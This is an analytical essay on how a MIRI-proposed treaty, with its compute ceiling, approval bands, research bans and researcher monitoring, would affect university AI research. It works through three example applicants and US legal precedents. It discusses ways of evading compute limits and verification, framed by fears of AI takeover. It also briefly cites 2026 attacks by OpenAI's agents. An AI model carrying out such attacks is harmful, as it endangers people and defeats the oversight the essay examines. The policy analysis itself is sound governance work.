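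The Asilomar pause lasted about seven months, and the scientists who gave up their experiments also designed the rules for restarting them. Soviet scientists carried on throughout. MIRI's ceiling might last for decades, and academics would give up experiments mainly because of what companies might build. The pause is therefore evidence that researchers will accept a short stop that they control, but not that they would accept a long one that governments impose.

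American cryptographers instead challenged their government in court. From the 1950s, the United States treated encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In the 1990s officials told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he would have to register as an arms dealer to publish his encryption program internationally. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that source code is speech protected by the US constitution. In 2000 an appeals court agreed, in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor.

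These controls also set a numerical limit, and for several years companies could easily export encryption only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, another Berkeley student, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university workstations. The government had just begun to permit 56-bit keys on certain conditions, and in 2000 it lifted most of the restrictions. Researchers had shown publicly that the 40-bit limit was obsolete, but they also had powerful allies, since software companies were losing foreign sales and online shopping needed strong encryption.

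Academics who opposed a compute ceiling could not count on the same legal argument. The courts protected the publication of code, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP involves operating machinery, at a cost of about a million dollars. The rulings would be more relevant to MIRI's separate restrictions on algorithms research, which could stop an American professor from publishing a better training method.

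## Can exemptions, approvals and tiers protect ordinary research?

Exemptions and approvals could protect most large scientific training runs from a ceiling, but they would do much less to protect low-compute research on AI methods. MIRI's agreement restricts some research by its content, so an experiment could be illegal even if it used very little compute. Three invented applicants show how the possible designs differ.

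A doctoral student has one server with eight H100s and an idea for a better optimiser. Each test trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, each test takes about ten and a half hours. The student plans 50 tests, which total 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

A national consortium wants to train a fully open model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as the Swiss universities did with Apertus. That would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A biology laboratory wants to train a protein model with 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than ESM3 used. Half of the largest British award of public computing time would cover this training.

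The table assumes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP wherever the design includes one, and leaves MIRI's research bans aside for now.

| Design | Student | Consortium | Biology laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval band from 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Forbidden, unless it cuts its training text by 84% | Allowed with approval |
| Exemption for safe applications | Not needed | Unlikely to qualify | Could qualify |
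| Exemption for universities | Not needed | Exempt | Exempt, if part of a university |
| Budget of 10^21 FLOP a month | Eight tests a month | 525 years | 83 years |
| Shared supervised facilities | Might have to move the server | Still over the ceiling | Allowed, in a declared facility |
| Limit on companies' research compute | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Open sharing of research | Could study frontier methods | Could copy frontier methods | Little change |

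### An approval band

In MIRI's approval band, a developer would have to give the agreement's technical body access to all the training data and code. The American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes. Scher and colleagues would have the inspectors check that the code uses only methods on a whitelist maintained by the technical body. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities. It would also agree in advance on small changes engineers could make during the run.

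The biology laboratory would probably get approval if it used a standard architecture. A new architecture designed for proteins would not be on the whitelist, so the laboratory would have to get it added or give it up. The run would also be so close to 10^24 that repeating part of it after a hardware fault might push the total over. Inspectors could look at unpublished sequences or patients' data but could not take copies away.

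The consortium's run is over the ceiling. It could keep the size of the model and use less text:

10^24 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^12 tokens

That is about a sixth of the text it planned to use. Researchers would still get a large, fully open model to study, but it would be weaker.

The student's 50 tests would need no approval, even if their compute were added together. But Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which researchers train many variants to find the best settings. If the student needed 100 tests, the total would be 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and an inspector could treat the whole search as one run in the approval band.

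The band weakens the ceiling only a little, because developers in it could use only approved methods. However, inspectors could enforce this more easily for code than for data. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that improvements in training data could be hard to detect, and that methods for proving which data trained a model need more work. This gap could be serious, because better data saved more compute than better methods did in Patel and Han's small models.

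### Exemptions for particular applications

The technical body that MIRI proposes could also exempt activities that its head considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt project could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and one in the band could expect approval by default. Either the United States or China could veto any exemption. In the online draft of *Article IV*, an exemption would instead need a two-thirds vote of the governing council.

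The protein model is a good candidate for an exemption, since it would do little to bring superintelligence closer. But regulators worry most about misuse in biology, and Biden's executive order set its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than for others. An exemption designed with superintelligence in mind might therefore allow a model that a biosecurity agency would want to stop.

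The consortium would have more trouble because a general language model is not a specific application. It could train a specialised translation model, but that would be of limited use to researchers studying how general models work.

An exemption for specialised applications weakens the ceiling because developers often build specialised systems on general ones. A medical chatbot has to understand ordinary language, so a company could use a medical exemption to train a largely general model. An authority could limit the exemption to designs that wouldn't work in another field, but this would exclude many scientific models, since transformers can process text as well as proteins.

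Scher suggests testing the model itself. An agreement could limit computer code to 5% of the training data, for example, and require a low score on tests of AI research skill. He adds that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score would not prove that the model was safe.

### Exemptions for universities

New York exempts its own universities from reporting duties, and an agreement could exempt universities everywhere from a ceiling. All three projects could then go ahead if the consortium and the laboratory counted as academic. But this exemption would also weaken the ceiling more than any of the others. A university with sole use of Germany's JUPITER could pass 10^25 FLOP in twelve days, which is more compute than DeepSeek-R1 took. Companies would have a strong incentive to run their largest experiments in joint laboratories with universities, and a government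 could run a national AI project from a campus.

MIRI's argument leaves little room for such an exemption, because a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if a university built it. A commenter on another treaty proposal, *international treaty for global compute caps*, raised the same objection to exempting a multinational consortium. Scher lists "rogue academics" among the main groups that might break research restrictions, along with secret government projects and established AI companies. He expects the academics to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach to AI.

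A compromise would be a separate ceiling of 10^25 FLOP for universities. The consortium could then train its full model, but any company that found an academic partner could train one just as large.

### A budget that renews each month

A monthly budget would limit the total compute of all a group's experiments. Suppose the budget were 10^21 FLOP, which would have covered half of the innovations on Barnett's list. The student's server can perform about 8 × 10^21 FLOP in a month, so it would have to sit idle seven-eighths of the time. The 50 tests would take six months instead of three weeks. Even the median set-up of four A100s could exceed the budget if it ran continuously.

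The two large projects would be impossible unless groups could pool their budgets. If 50 universities did so, they could train the protein model in 20 months and the language model in about ten and a half years.

A budget is attractive because it would restrict companies much more than a per-experiment ceiling does. OpenAI could run thousands of experiments just below a ceiling, but a budget would give it the same monthly total as the student's group, unless it could split itself into many small groups on paper.

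A budget would do less to prevent discoveries that need little compute. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so one group could run 25 projects of that size every month. A budget would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to track the total use of small clusters, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of around eight H100s.

### Shared supervised facilities

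Universities could instead keep their chips in supervised, shared data centres and use them remotely. MIRI's agreement would require supervision for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The student's server is only half that size, but Scher and colleagues count chips in the same place together. One of their examples of a cluster that needs supervision is three servers of eight H100s each in one building. If two neighbouring groups also had servers like the student's, the university would have 120 days to get the site declared or move the chips to a declared facility.

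Scher and colleagues do not think this would be very burdensome, since many people already rent computing remotely. They are probably right about the student, as long as the facility gives the server's owner priority. The administration could be more of a nuisance, because a university would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

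Technical restrictions could cause more harm. To ensure that chips only run existing models, the technical body could require slow connections between them, which would effectively prevent training. The student's tests would be legal but impractical across servers restricted this way. The consortium and the laboratory need thousands of chips with fast connections, so they would depend on the few sites where inspectors allowed large training runs.

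Supervised facilities would strengthen a ceiling, because inspectors could check what the chips were doing. They would not help with clusters too small to need supervision, such as the student's single server. That server is large enough for about half of the innovations on Barnett's list.

### Limits on companies alone

Larsen and Dean would restrict only AI companies, which would leave all three applicants unrestricted. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to about a fifth, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The cap they suggest for capabilities research is lower, at 15%.

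Companies might publish their figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects they had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Larsen and Dean estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. One of their main worries is that companies could use outside computers. A university partner would be an obvious source, so auditors might eventually have to check academic machines too.

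Extending the cap itself to universities would stop most of the student's tests, because all of them would count as capabilities research and fall under the server's 15% cap.

IFP, a think tank, has proposed a conditional version that would encourage companies to move resources away from risky kinds of automated AI research once that research passed a set threshold. Larsen and Dean want to start in January 2027, but they think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the time to put a more durable agreement in place, such as MIRI's or the plan their own organisation published in the summer.

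### Open sharing of research

That plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, set out its four principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026): slow down, make AI research public, spread the technology widely, and be able to reverse the build-up of chips if the deal fails. None of these principles limits the size of a single experiment. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check on the others.

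A METR employee writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the openness would let outsiders see almost anything a company's own researchers could see, including training code and the results of scaling experiments. Outsiders could also run the same experiments, such as fine-tuning a frontier model, although nobody could look at the weights directly.

The student would gain a lot from this, assuming someone paid for the computing. The consortium could use the best available methods instead of working them out again, and Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up. The employee thinks openness would also make safety rules easier to write and enforce, because outside experts could see whether a company was complying.

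Openness could also speed up the research that the plan is meant to slow. One commenter on the announcement feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted security clearances and criminal penalties instead of openness. A member of the project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reply cited the plan's significant measures to slow algorithmic progress.

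Companies would have to give up very valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The METR employee expects a more limited system based on outside audits. The plan puts the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%.

### Why MIRI also restricts the content of research

MIRI's compute limits would gradually lose their effect if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches other than deep learning, which might need far less compute. They point out that people learn from much less data than today's AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist. If someone found one, they might be able to train a dangerous system on a small cluster that no inspector had noticed.

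Article VIII of their agreement therefore restricts research in four areas:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly increase capabilities or reduce the compute required
- methods for training across many separate sites, or for evading the compute limits
- the manufacture of AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient chips

The technical body would classify each restricted project as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody would be allowed to conduct, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research.

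Article VIII does not exempt research that uses little compute. If the technical body banned work on new optimisers, the student could not legally run even one test of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Using a smaller model or replacing the experiment with a mathematical proof would not make the work legal, and the student's supervisor would be breaking the rules too.

The biology laboratory's single run would use more than 8,000 times as much compute as one of the student's tests, but it would be more likely to get permission because the agreement encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery. A university therefore could not use the ceiling alone to work out how much the agreement would restrict its research.

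The ban's scope is unclear. The text refers to methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce compute, so an optimiser that saved 10% would probably be legal. But in their notes, Scher and colleagues describe a much broader ban, on any research that could make training more efficient. That would include the student's project and much ordinary academic work on machine learning.

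The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement to frontier methods that increases capabilities or efficiency, training methods designed for consumer hardware, and research into any kind of AI beyond machine learning. The "poor lab" that trained Puro-2B on gaming cards stayed below 10^22 FLOP, but work on how to train models well on such cards could still be restricted.

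### Delays and checks on researchers

Under the online Article IV, the inspecting agency would have 30 days to object to a run in the approval band, and the run would count as approved if it didn't. Thirty days is about a quarter of the 123 days that the median project in Hao's survey lasted. The agency could extend the period as often as it liked, although governments could appeal. Scher and colleagues' version sets no deadline.

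For a large project, waiting could be expensive. The Swiss consortium trained Apertus on up to 4,096 GPUs. If that many stood idle for 30 days, the loss would be:

4,096 × 24 × 30 ≈ 2.9 million GPU hours

That is about half of what the larger Apertus model's whole run took. Other users could fill the gap if the managers knew about the delay in advance, but an order to pause a run midway would give them little time to plan.

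The student would face different checks under Article IX, which would have each country create an agency to keep in touch with researchers who work near restricted subjects, punish violations and contain accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. If officials monitored the larger group, it would presumably include many academics, since most of the papers come from universities.

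Under Scher's list of 28 possible measures, researchers whose work resembled restricted research might have to register their plans in advance and submit their results before publishing. Other options include software that monitors their work computers, secure offices without personal devices, and lie detectors. Scher is mapping the possibilities, and he warns that some may prove undesirable. He also acknowledges that well-intentioned officials could harm legitimate research, and that others could use the same tools for political repression.

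The student would struggle to comply with advance registration, because researchers often cannot predict what an idea will lead to. While testing why one optimiser is more stable than another, the student might discover a much more efficient one. The student would then have to report the discovery and keep it secret.

Some people would avoid the whole area. Scher expects criminal penalties to reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He does not estimate how many researchers would also abandon permitted work close to the legal limit.

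### Would American courts allow it?

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers academic AI research. It probably also covers the algorithms people write to train models, but not the weights, because they are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas.

A rule that forbids publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

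The closest precedent for MIRI's ban is a 1979 case about *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal court blocked the article, but a newspaper then published much the same information and the government dropped the case. The ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher also point out that the government could show what a hydrogen bomb does, while in 2025 it had no comparable evidence about AI. The government could cite the 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents, but they were far less destructive than a nuclear explosion.

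Approval rules have a better chance in court. Even if a court decided that they restricted speech, it could still accept them if they set clear standards, required quick decisions, gave applicants access to the courts and put the burden of proof on the government. MIRI's procedure would need changes to meet that test, since either country's inspectors can refuse a run and the online draft allows unlimited extensions.

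The student would therefore have a reasonable case against a ban on publishing the optimiser, but the consortium would have a weak case against the ceiling. This protection applies only in the United States. If American courts struck down the research ban, China might decide that the United States was no longer keeping to the agreement.

### Can the rules be kept narrow and adjustable?

Supporters reply that the restrictions would affect few people and leave most science alone. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and want to do it as narrowly as possible. Their later wording is narrower than the online draft's. Researchers could also ask the technical body whether a project was legal, and request a change if they thought it had drawn the line in the wrong place. Scher thinks AI systems could do much of the reviewing, faster than a committee and with less private information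 exposed to human inspectors.

Scher and colleagues also emphasise that the details of their proposed agreement can change, and they would accept some changes that would help universities, such as letting them keep AI chips alongside other computers. The online version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, explains that its numbers are best guesses, included to make the text more concrete. MIRI also proposes a conference every three years to review the agreement.

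These replies are more convincing for the consortium and the laboratory than for the student. Negotiators could raise the ceiling to 10^25 FLOP or write a clear exemption for protein models. A rule that allows research on optimisers but forbids discovering a very good one is much harder to write.

The agreement would also be easier to tighten than to relax. The head of the technical body could use the thirty-day emergency power to lower the compute thresholds, reduce the permitted cluster size or restrict more research. Scher and colleagues already think that the limit of 16 H100-equivalents might have to fall to eight, the size of the student's server. A permanent change in either direction would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either country could keep a restriction in place long after researchers had shown that it was unnecessary.
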